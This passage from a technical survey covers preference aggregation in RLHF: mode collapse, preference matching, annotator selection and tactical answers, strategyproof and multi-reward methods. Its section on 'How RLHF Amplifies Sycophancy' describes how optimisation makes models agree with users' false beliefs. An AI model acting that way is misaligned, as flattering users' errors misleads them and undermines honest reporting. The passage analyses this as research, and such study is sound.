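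Better training algorithms would not prevent this result, because it is optimal under the objective itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that common settings make a single cluster of responses the optimum. In their example, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 (β = 1,000 in the convention used here) in effect leaves one response. With no penalty, the optimum is to give the highest-scoring response every time, however small its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that the goal of maximising average reward is a more basic cause of the problem than weak regularisation or too little exploration.

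Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, warn that optimisation concentrates behaviour around a majoritarian compromise and can marginalise minority views. In the lending example, however, the majority loses out.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Jiancong Xiao, Weijie Su, Qi Long and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority's preferences. They analyse it in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), later published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. A high β is one cause. At β = 10, a response that 70% of annotators prefer gets more than 99% of the probability.

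The other cause is the base policy, which can produce collapse even at β = 1. Suppose the base policy gives response A 99 times as often as response B, but 60% of annotators prefer B. Training shifts the odds towards B by a factor of only 1.5, so the model still gives A 98.5% of the time.

The researchers sampled pairs of responses and found that the base policy's odds were often this lopsided. They suspect that this is partly due to length, because each extra word makes a particular text less probable. The finding is therefore harder to interpret, since any one long answer is improbable even if the view it expresses is common.

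Their remedy, preference matching, aims for a policy that gives each response with probability

π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y')), summed over all responses y'

To find an objective with this optimum, they look for a term R that depends only on a response's own probability. For one prompt, the policy maximises Σ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)). At the maximum, rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) must be the same for every response. Under the target policy, rᵢ equals log πᵢ plus a constant, so

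R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant

The solutions are R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The two constants change the objective by the same amount for every policy, so the developer can drop them and maximise

E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

The second term, which replaces the penalty for moving away from the base policy, is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The new objective has the same optimum as the old one with β = 1 and a base policy that gives every response equally often. In the lending example, the model would therefore give A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, whatever the base policy was.

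These shares match the reward model's predictions, which differ from the annotators' preferences. No annotator ranks the refusal first, yet it gets 11%. The recommendation gets a smaller share than the overview, although 60 annotators prefer the recommendation. If each response's share matched the proportion of annotators who rank it first, the recommendation would get 60% and the overview 40%.

The entropy term causes a practical problem in language, because it rewards the model for spreading probability over all possible strings of words, and almost all of them are gibberish. When the researchers trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model, on the plain objective, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step. One sample from a Llama 2 7B model trained this way repeated the word "thank"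 over and over.

They therefore use the entropy term only where the base policy's probability is above a threshold, and keep the old penalty elsewhere. To test this conditional version, they trained both models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For each test prompt they generated two responses and measured the KL divergence between the language model's odds and the reward model's odds. The largest improvements behind their headline range of 29% to 41% were:

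| | Mismatch with reward model | Entropy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary RLHF | 2.23 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama 2 7B, preference matching | 1.57 | 0.79 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, ordinary RLHF | 1.16 | 1.85 | 110 |
| OPT-1.3B, preference matching | 0.68 | 1.71 | 229 |

The method was meant to preserve variety. It reduced the mismatch, but it also reduced entropy, so the text became less varied. The researchers suggest the model may have focused on responses above the threshold. They also chose the best of three thresholds for each comparison and did not ask people whether the new policies represented their views better.

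GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different target, in which the developer sets a threshold for what counts as a good response and every response that meets it is equally likely. They raise the reward of good responses that the base policy seldom gives, by just enough to cancel the policy's bias against them. If A and B both met the threshold, each would get half the probability, whether the vote between them was 60–40 or 90–10.

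### How much variety models lose

Researchers have reported since 2023 that preference training narrows the range of models' outputs. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) summarises early studies in which RLHF concentrated a model's answers to survey questions on a few options. More recent work shows that other training stages can narrow outputs as much or more.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through the same three stages. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety:

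| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimisation | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Preference optimisation accounts for about a third of the loss of variety in Instruct and very little of it in Think, which had already lost most of its variety. The researchers think this earlier loss probably happened because Think's example answers came from only two AI models. A GPT model judged some of the comparison pairs, so the figures don't isolate the effect of disagreement among human annotators.

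The loss was especially large on contested topics, with Think's variety falling by 78% on prompts from PRISM. But a model that always gave a balanced overview of several views would also score low on this measure. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which perspectives disappeared, or whether any did.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured values more directly by giving 21 finished models the everyday prompts from their five-country survey. In English, nearly all the responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and together they covered only 41% of the participants' positions. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional values in Hindi. Because the models were already finished, the study can't show how much of the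 narrowness came from preference training.

Some studies find little or no narrowing. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared models before and after alignment on OpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions, and found that for most models the variety of arguments supporting a given value fell slightly or stayed about the same. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than the human or other target text they should resemble. Narrowing is therefore common but not inevitable. None of these studies traces a known split among annotators through to the finished policy, so the evidence for preference collapse in deployed models is weaker than the mathematics alone might suggest.

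### How optimisation amplifies sycophancy

A slight bias in the labels can grow in the same way as a slight lead. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models that endorse a user's false belief. Let p be the probability that the base policy agrees with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(β × reward) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over responses that correct the user. They prove that optimisation changes the probability of agreement by

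p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over all responses. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the base policy almost never agrees, p is close to zero and moderate optimisation changes little.

Because of the exponential, a few very high rewards can outweigh many low ones. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user half the time and every correction has a reward of 0. One in ten agreeing responses is charming and has a reward of 2, while the rest have a reward of −0.5. Agreeing responses therefore have a lower average reward than corrections, at −0.25. At β = 0.5, the share of responses that agree falls slightly, to 49%, but it rises to 56% at β = 1 and exceeds 99.9% at β = 5. A developer who checked only average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would miss the problem.

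Under weak optimisation, average rewards determine whether agreement becomes more or less common. Shapira and colleagues relate these averages to the preference labels by taking every pair of one agreeing and one correcting response and averaging the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, agreement has the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds are positive. They can be negative even if annotators favour agreement in most pairs, for example if they prefer the agreeing response by 55 to 45 in nine pairs and the correcting response by 99 to 1 in the tenth pair.

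A reward model can learn to favour agreement with the user even from data that covers both sides of a debate, because annotators may like supportive answers whatever the user believes. Annotators may also share the user's misconception, so the researchers conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses.

To measure how often reward models favour sycophancy, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses, which optimises more strongly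 for reward, made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and less sycophantic on the others.

The researchers also derive the smallest correction that prevents an increase in agreement. The developer subtracts (1/β) log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each agreeing response whenever this quantity is positive. This restores the base policy's rate of agreement, which may already be too high. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which of the user's beliefs are false. The researchers have not tested it in training.

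### When concentrating on one answer is right

When a question has a correct answer, optimisation should favour the best response, because choosing by lottery would sometimes give a wrong one. The preference-matching researchers accept this and limit their target to prompts where the answer depends on opinion.

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, Olmo 3 Think got 93% right at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute less than 10% of the lost variety on HumanEval, a programming test, to narrowing among correct programs. But concentration also strengthens a model's mistakes. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made every model less accurate than using its single most probable answer.

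An AI judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although they were 63% less varied. Someone who wants one story is better off, but thousands of people who ask for one will get similar stories.

For the lending question, a developer might still want to give everyone the response with the highest average welfare, but comparisons don't identify that response, as the two populations with identical votes showed. Raising β from 1 to 10 increases average welfare from 0.74 to 0.92 in the first population, where B is best, but reduces it from 0.62 to 0.48 in the second, where A is best.

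A mixture can protect against this uncertainty. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% produces an average welfare of 0.74 in either population. Always giving A could lower it to 0.60, and always giving B could lower it to 0.46.

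## Who influences the result: selection, instructions and tactical answers

Every method so far starts from annotators' preferences, so whoever picks the annotators influences the result under any aggregation rule. In the lending example, suppose a hiring test turns away 11 of the 40 annotators who put the recommendation (A) last. The remaining 89 give A 120 Borda points and the overview (B) 118, so A gets the higher reward. The number of comparisons each person labels also affects the result. With all 100 annotators, A wins if each of the 60 who favour it labels over a third more comparisons than each of the other 40.

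### Recruiting and screening annotators

For InstructGPT, OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text and rank model responses, then compared the results with their own answers. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts. The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic criteria, it also asked candidates to name the cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

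Testing whether people agree with the researchers screens out careless people on factual questions, but on the lending question it would also screen out careful people who disagree.

Customers also influenced the result, because they wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees.

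*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documents behind six model families from five companies. It reports that, for its early comparisons, Anthropic mainly hired experienced American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and kept the most prolific, without filtering them by agreement. This helps explain why about 20 people supplied most of the data, roughly 4% each.

Developers have since disclosed less. Chalkidis found nothing further about how OpenAI chose annotators for GPT-4 or later models. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 and its September 2026 system card say that outside platforms engage and manage its workers. Google says it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but it is unclear whether these include preference comparisons.

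### Instructions and what they leave open

While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed that order. It also told annotators to reward openness about uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this instruction is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with one fairly clear answer. In the lending example, the same instruction might have persuaded some of the 60 to choose the overview.

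Anthropic gave its crowdworkers less direction and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges. They measured it on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset from Peking University. They took 21 principles that members of the public had helped to write, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better followed each principle.

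The principles conflicted on 15–20% of response pairs, so annotators had to prioritise one over another. On the rest, either no principle favoured a response or every principle that did favoured the same one. When the principles agreed, human annotators chose the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a commentary on the study, concludes that the principles people write down can differ considerably from those they enforce.

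"Arbitrary" is too strong, because the annotators were not given this list. They may have followed a reasonable principle that was not on it, or GPT-4o may have misjudged a pair. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but its own judgments defined that consensus.

### AI judges and written principles

An AI judge makes the principles explicit, but they still need to be weighted. In the version of Constitutional AI that Anthropic described publicly, the judge applies one principle, drawn from the list, to each comparison. A principle's influence therefore depends on how often it is drawn. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, and the list has three rules against giving personal advice and one in favour of frankness, the judge will on average apply a rule against advice three times as often as the rule for frankness.

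The choice of judge matters as well. Buyl and colleagues inferred how each annotator or model ranked the 21 principles from its choices when they conflicted. They then counted how many pairs of principles a model ordered differently from the human annotators:

| Model | Anthropic's data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Llama 3 8B | 14% | 16% |
| Reward model based on Mistral 7B | 21% | 16% |
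| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

The two reward models had trained on the human comparisons, so their closer match was expected. The other three are general-purpose models from 2024. On Anthropic's data, they tended to rank support for democracy, human rights and non-Western views near the top, while the human annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. Replacing these annotators with one of these models would therefore change the order of priorities even if the principles stayed the same.

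### Changing the annotators or the way they are combined

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much such choices affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Participants used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different parts of the data. GPT-4o mini scored the results.

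Models trained on one group's ratings differed slightly from models trained on an equal number of ratings from another group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal, so these differences don't represent a single view held by each group.

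The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect. The table shows how far each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models:

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

The amount of data may explain part of this. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the dataset. But averaging also leaves only one rating per response, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. An average retains some of a minority's strong objection, which a majority vote drops. The choice of rule changed the model in this experiment, but a lower toxicity score doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents its raters better.

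Ouyang and colleagues found that the choice of labelers mattered less. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. However, both groups came from the same suppliers, and InstructGPT was so much better at following instructions that people with quite different values could all have preferred it.

### Tactical answers

So far the annotators have all answered honestly. Suppose 21 of the 60 who favour A see B as A's main rival and mark the refusal (C) as better than B, although they believe the opposite. B falls from 140 Borda points to 119, and C rises from 40 to 61. A still has 120, so it now wins. The other 40 can't counter this, because they already rank B first and A last.

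A's lead grows as more of the 60 answer tactically. If 40 do, A's fitted reward is about 0.27 higher than B's. With an optimisation strength of β = 10 and a base policy that gives the three responses equally often, the model then recommends a course of action 93% of the time, compared with 4.5% under honest answers.

People can also gain from tactical answers under majority rule. In the example of the three groups of 33 whose preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery picks each response a third of the time. If the group that ranks A over B over C claims to like B best, B beats both competitors by 66 to 33 and the lottery always picks it. The group gains if it values B at more than the average of the three responses.

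A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the other voters do. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins, if it meets these conditions:

- It always picks a single winner, without using chance.
- At least three candidates can win.
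- Voters may rank the candidates in any order.

With only two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the candidate the voter likes less. With three or more, the theorem guarantees that some set of votes gives at least one voter a reason to lie. It doesn't show that such cases are common, or that voters know enough about one another to exploit them.

### Taking the median of annotators' weights

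*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators whose values are weighted sums of known features. In one example with two features, one annotator cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. Response a has half a unit of each feature, while response b has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

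Adding the annotators' honest values gives 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so a wins and the first annotator gets a value of 0.5. If the first annotator instead pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as the other annotator likes it, their opinions of that feature cancel out. Then b wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and the first annotator gets 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single tactical annotator can reduce average welfare almost to zero under an existing method of this kind. Strategyproof methods, under which annotators gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, can also lose welfare. Without further assumptions, any such method with k annotators can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof method can amount to letting one annotator dictate the result, and that annotator's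 favourite may be worthless to everybody else.

One alternative replaces the average with the median. Suppose five annotators' weights on directness are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5. Both the average and the median are 1. If the last annotator exaggerates and reports 50, the average rises to 10 but the median stays at 1. An annotator whose weight is above the median can change the median only by reporting a weight below it, which moves the result further from what they want.

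The method estimates each annotator's weights from that person's comparisons, then takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it considers every set of medians consistent with the data and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that an annotator's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The limit is higher if the comparisons cover the possible policies poorly.

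The proof assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently. If warmer responses were always less direct, an annotator might lie about warmth to change directness. The developer must also know who made each comparison and collect many comparisons from each person. The welfare guarantee requires the number of comparisons per person to grow faster than the square of the number of annotators.

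That guarantee also relies on the median being close to the average when there are many annotators, which it isn't when opinions are lopsided. In the college-aid example, the grant information changes users' welfare by a median of −0.05 but an average of 0.16, however many people the developer asks. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far people are from the middle, so it also gives no extra weight to the students who really do have the most at stake.

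### Voting on each query or drawing an annotator at random

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that each person values an option as a weighted sum of its features, but they consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. They summarise the model's behaviour by its impact, which is the average amount of each feature that its choices add compared with choosing by coin toss. A person's welfare is then the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the person's weight on that feature.

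One strategyproof method is to vote separately on each query. An extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it. A false vote on one query can't help a person on another, because each vote affects only its own query and a person's welfare is the average over all queries. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because each vote has only two options.

Another method, random dictatorship, picks an annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. Annotators gain nothing by lying, because their answers matter only if they are picked, and then an honest answer gets them what they want. This remains true with three or more responses, unlike with the vote on pairs. In the lending example, the model would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. That mixture produced an average welfare of 0.74 in both populations with identical votes.

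A developer doesn't have to store a separate model for each annotator. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a single model can match the average welfare each person gets from the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The model may still answer some queries differently than the lottery would.

They also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof when annotators choose with perfect consistency. This is compatible with the lending example because the two cases use the reward differently. Suppose the model always chooses between two of the three responses, is given each pair equally often, and follows the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities. If 21 annotators falsely rank C above B, the model still picks A just as often overall, because the fit matches A's average vote share. But it picks B less often and C more often, which leaves those annotators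 worse off. Lying helps them when the developer instead optimises the model towards whichever response has the highest reward.

To measure the cost of random dictatorship, Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices. They estimated each person's weights and compared the average welfare under the lottery with the highest achievable:

| Choices | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% |
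| Which language-model response is better | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% |

Zero welfare here means doing no better than a coin toss, so the lottery achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain on language-model responses. Those responses came from the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, and the analysis covered 2,387 of its annotators. Some annotators were worse off under the lottery than with a coin toss, as some were under pooled RLHF and under the policy with the highest average welfare. The lottery lost the least welfare where majorities were largest.

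The loss has no such limit in the worst case. In the college-aid example, a random dictatorship would show the grant information only 20% of the time, and the result gets worse as the group with the most at stake gets smaller. A random dictatorship also lets people with dangerous views choose their share of the answers, so a developer would have to exclude some responses first.

### Who has a reason to misreport

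Both papers assume that people may misreport their preferences, but neither measures how often they do. Paid annotators have little reason to misreport. Their pay doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves, and OpenAI's contractors couldn't see where customers would use a response. To lie effectively, an annotator would also have to guess which response was the main rival to their favourite. When one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, an honest ranking already puts their favourite first, so lying could help only by affecting the results for similar prompts.

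Annotators do have the opportunity to answer tactically. If OpenAI's 40 contractors had shared the work equally, nine of them would have supplied over a fifth of the labels, about the proportion of false answers needed in the lending example. Since most comparisons had only one annotator, a false answer would have been hard to spot.

Annotators have a stronger motive to give the answers the developer wants. A candidate who needs 75% agreement with the researchers to be hired does better by guessing the researchers' ranking than by giving their own. Neither the median nor the lottery removes this incentive, because both are designed for annotators who care about the model's behaviour, not about being hired.

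People outside the workforce may care much more about the model's answers. A company might want the model to recommend its products, and a campaign group or government might want it to favour one side of a dispute. The easiest way for them to influence the model is probably through open feedback, such as rating buttons in a chatbot, where one organisation can create many accounts. A strategyproof rule does not protect against fake accounts. Under random dictatorship, an organisation that controls 10% of the accounts decides 10% of the answers, even if it reports its preferences truthfully.

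The developer has the most influence, even if every annotator answers honestly, because it chooses the annotators, their instructions and the responses they compare. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave someone to decide how much weight each person's preferences get, and point out that ordinary RLHF already sets those weights implicitly through the choice of annotators.

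## Using more than one reward

If a developer could tell the 60 annotators in the lending example from the 40, it could give the 60 the recommendation and the 40 the overview instead of choosing between A and B. The developer would not need to know how strongly each side felt, and average welfare would be 1 in both of the populations with identical votes, higher than any single response achieves in either.

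Several proposals involve learning more than one reward, or one policy that answers different groups differently. They vary in how much the developer has to know about the people involved.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a reward r_u for each group u of annotators, then train one policy against all of them. The goal is to find the policy π that maximises

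min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The developer has to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not which group that person belongs to. The method starts with one reward model for each group the developer thinks exists. It assigns each annotator to the model that makes their choices most probable, refits each model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. At each step of policy training, the method then finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the policy for that group.

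Chakraborty and colleagues support this with what they call an impossibility theorem. It puts a lower limit on how far a single-reward policy falls short of the best policy for a given group, and the limit rises as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more unusual. But the comparison is with a policy made for that group alone. When two groups want different responses, no shared policy can match the best policy for each, so the max-min policy also falls short for at least one of them.

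In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators liked film reviews to be positive and 20% liked them short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the max-min policy produced short, positive ones. In a larger test, GPT-4 played annotators with two sets of tastes and then judged how often the trained model beat its starting point, Tulu2-7B:

| Training | Group 1 | Group 2 |
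|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, group 1 ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The annotators in the max-min set-up were evenly divided, so the first row is the fairest comparison. Group 2 gained 8 percentage points in that row, but the gains were only 1 to 3 points with two other pairs of groups. With 50 test prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

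A review can be both short and positive, but nobody can both give the sibling's lender a recommendation and withhold it. When preferences conflict in this way, the method depends on who is worst off, which comparisons don't show. In the first lending population, with no penalty, the max-min policy gives A 9% of the time and B the rest, which gives both groups an average value of 0.91. Group size makes no difference, so a group of four would have as much influence as a group of 40.

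Using more than one reward also creates practical problems. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs fewer resources, points to unstable training when objectives compete and to the resources that several reward models require.

### A panel of rewards that votes like the population

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, don't try to identify groups. They learn a small set of rewards r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to one, and treat each reward as a voter. The share of the panel that prefers y to y' is

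p̂(y over y') = Σ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(x, y) > rⱼ(x, y')]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The panel is ε-calibrated if the squared difference between p̂ and the true preference probability averages at most ε, over prompts and pairs of responses from the base policy.

In the lending example, two rewards together reproduce all three votes exactly, which no single reward could do. One ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 0.4. Three equally weighted rewards would reproduce the majority cycle.

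A panel can be small for the same reason an opinion poll can. If we draw k annotators at random and represent each with a reward function, the share of the panel that prefers one response to another has an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five reward functions therefore keep the typical error to at most 10 percentage points, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated panel is much harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even for one prompt with known vote shares, so a fast general method almost certainly doesn't exist.

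They therefore build the panel step by step. They train the first reward model on the observed vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, refitting the weights each time. The method needs no names or group labels, but it needs several annotators for each pair, which most datasets lack.

On four datasets with vote shares, panels of two to four rewards predicted those shares on new prompts better than any single reward could if it counted only as a vote for the response it ranks higher. Such a reward is easy to beat because it predicts 100–0 for a 60–40 split, while a Bradley–Terry model can predict 60–40. The comparison is most relevant under strong optimisation, which turns even a small lead in reward into a near-certain choice. The researchers scored existing responses with the rewards but did not train a policy on each.

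The votes also don't determine which panel to use. Suppose every pair among three responses splits 50–50. One calibrated panel puts half its weight on a reward that ranks A over B over C and half on a reward with the reverse ranking. Another puts half on B over A over C and half on C over A over B. If the developer trains a policy on each reward and picks one of the policies at random for every request, B is never the favoured response under the first panel but is favoured half the time under the second.

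A panel could contain a reward that most people would find repellent. Halpern and colleagues prove that the developer can remove rewards that disagree with the population much more than the best single reward does, with a limited loss of calibration. The guarantee is weak on divisive questions. If the best reward disagrees with a random annotator on 20% of comparisons, a cut-off of three times that rate is 60%, and the theorem allows half the panel's weight to be on rewards that disagree even more often than that.

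Once the policies are trained, a system could show responses from all of them, combine those responses into one statement, let the user choose a policy, or pick one at random. For the lending question, picking at random would give roughly the same mixture as random dictatorship, so some people would still get the answer meant for the other side. The researchers think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues.

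### One policy for overlapping groups

Chatbots often have information about a user from settings or earlier conversations. If every user belonged to exactly one group, a developer could run Nash learning separately for each group. But a person can be both a parent and a coffee expert, and the chatbot can give them only one response. Running it separately for each combination of groups is also difficult, because ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, most of them with very little data.

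Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, learn one policy π whose probabilities depend on all the groups a person belongs to. For a prompt with a fixed list of responses, they require that for every group k and every fixed lottery q,

P_k(q over π) − P_k(π over q) ≤ ε_k

where P_k is the preference probability within group k. In other words, no single lottery for the whole group would beat the policy by more than a small margin.

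The algorithm uses one comparison from each person and a record of the groups that person belongs to. It keeps a lottery and a weight for each group, and gives each person a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. After a comparison, it shifts the lotteries of that person's groups towards the winning response, and gives more weight to groups whose lottery would have done better than the mixture. The final policy averages the policies from every round. The error ε_k shrinks as more members of the group take part, and grows only slowly as groups are added.

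This guarantee does not require a common scale of value. If people also choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, with the same choice sharpness η, every group's distortion approaches the limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. A group's distortion compares the policy with the best fixed lottery for that group. It approaches 1 if nearly everyone in the group shares a favourite and the penalty allows it. Dividing people into groups has no such benefit if the groups reveal nothing about their preferences.

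Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured six groups, including everyone together and groups based on age, expertise and having children. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with various backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows average distortion for the worst-served group:

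| Policy | Coffee | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without the groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every response equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The low figures are encouraging because the simulated choices were perfectly consistent, and the theory sets no limit on distortion in that case. But on the coffee question, random choice served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did, and groupwise learning improved on random choice by only 0.04. Random choice did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were wrong. Both tests used a short list of options and treated ratings as comparable between people, and neither involved training a language model.

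### A reward for each person

Groups can be a poor guide to what any one member wants. Personal rewards avoid them by describing each person i as a mixture of a few shared tastes:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_Kφ_K(x, y)

Everyone shares the same base rewards φ, but each person has their own weights wᵢ. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns both together by minimising the logistic loss over comparisons labelled with the annotator's identity. Each person's weights are non-negative and add up to one. For a new person, it keeps the base rewards fixed and learns only the weights. In the lending example, two base rewards would be enough, and one comparison between A and B would show which side a person was on.

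On PRISM, the dataset from people born in 75 countries, the method predicted which response a newcomer would prefer 71.0% of the time, using about four examples from that person. A single reward was right 61.0% of the time. Two earlier personalised methods did worse than the single reward on newcomers, at 59.0% and 58.2%. On Reddit summaries the gain was much smaller, 66.7% against 64.3%, even with 50 examples from each newcomer. Annotators may have less to disagree about when they judge summaries.

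Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also choose which questions to ask. For each question, they pick the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain under the current weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. They then asked 28 volunteers to make 15 comparisons each, and used the results to tailor GPT-4o's answers. The volunteers preferred the tailored answer to the default 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The volunteers did not compare their tailored answers with answers tailored to somebody else, so part of the gain may come from changes that anyone would have liked.

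*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists alternatives that need fewer resources than a separate model for each person, such as adding small user-specific add-ons to a shared model, or having the shared model write several responses and using the personal reward to pick one.

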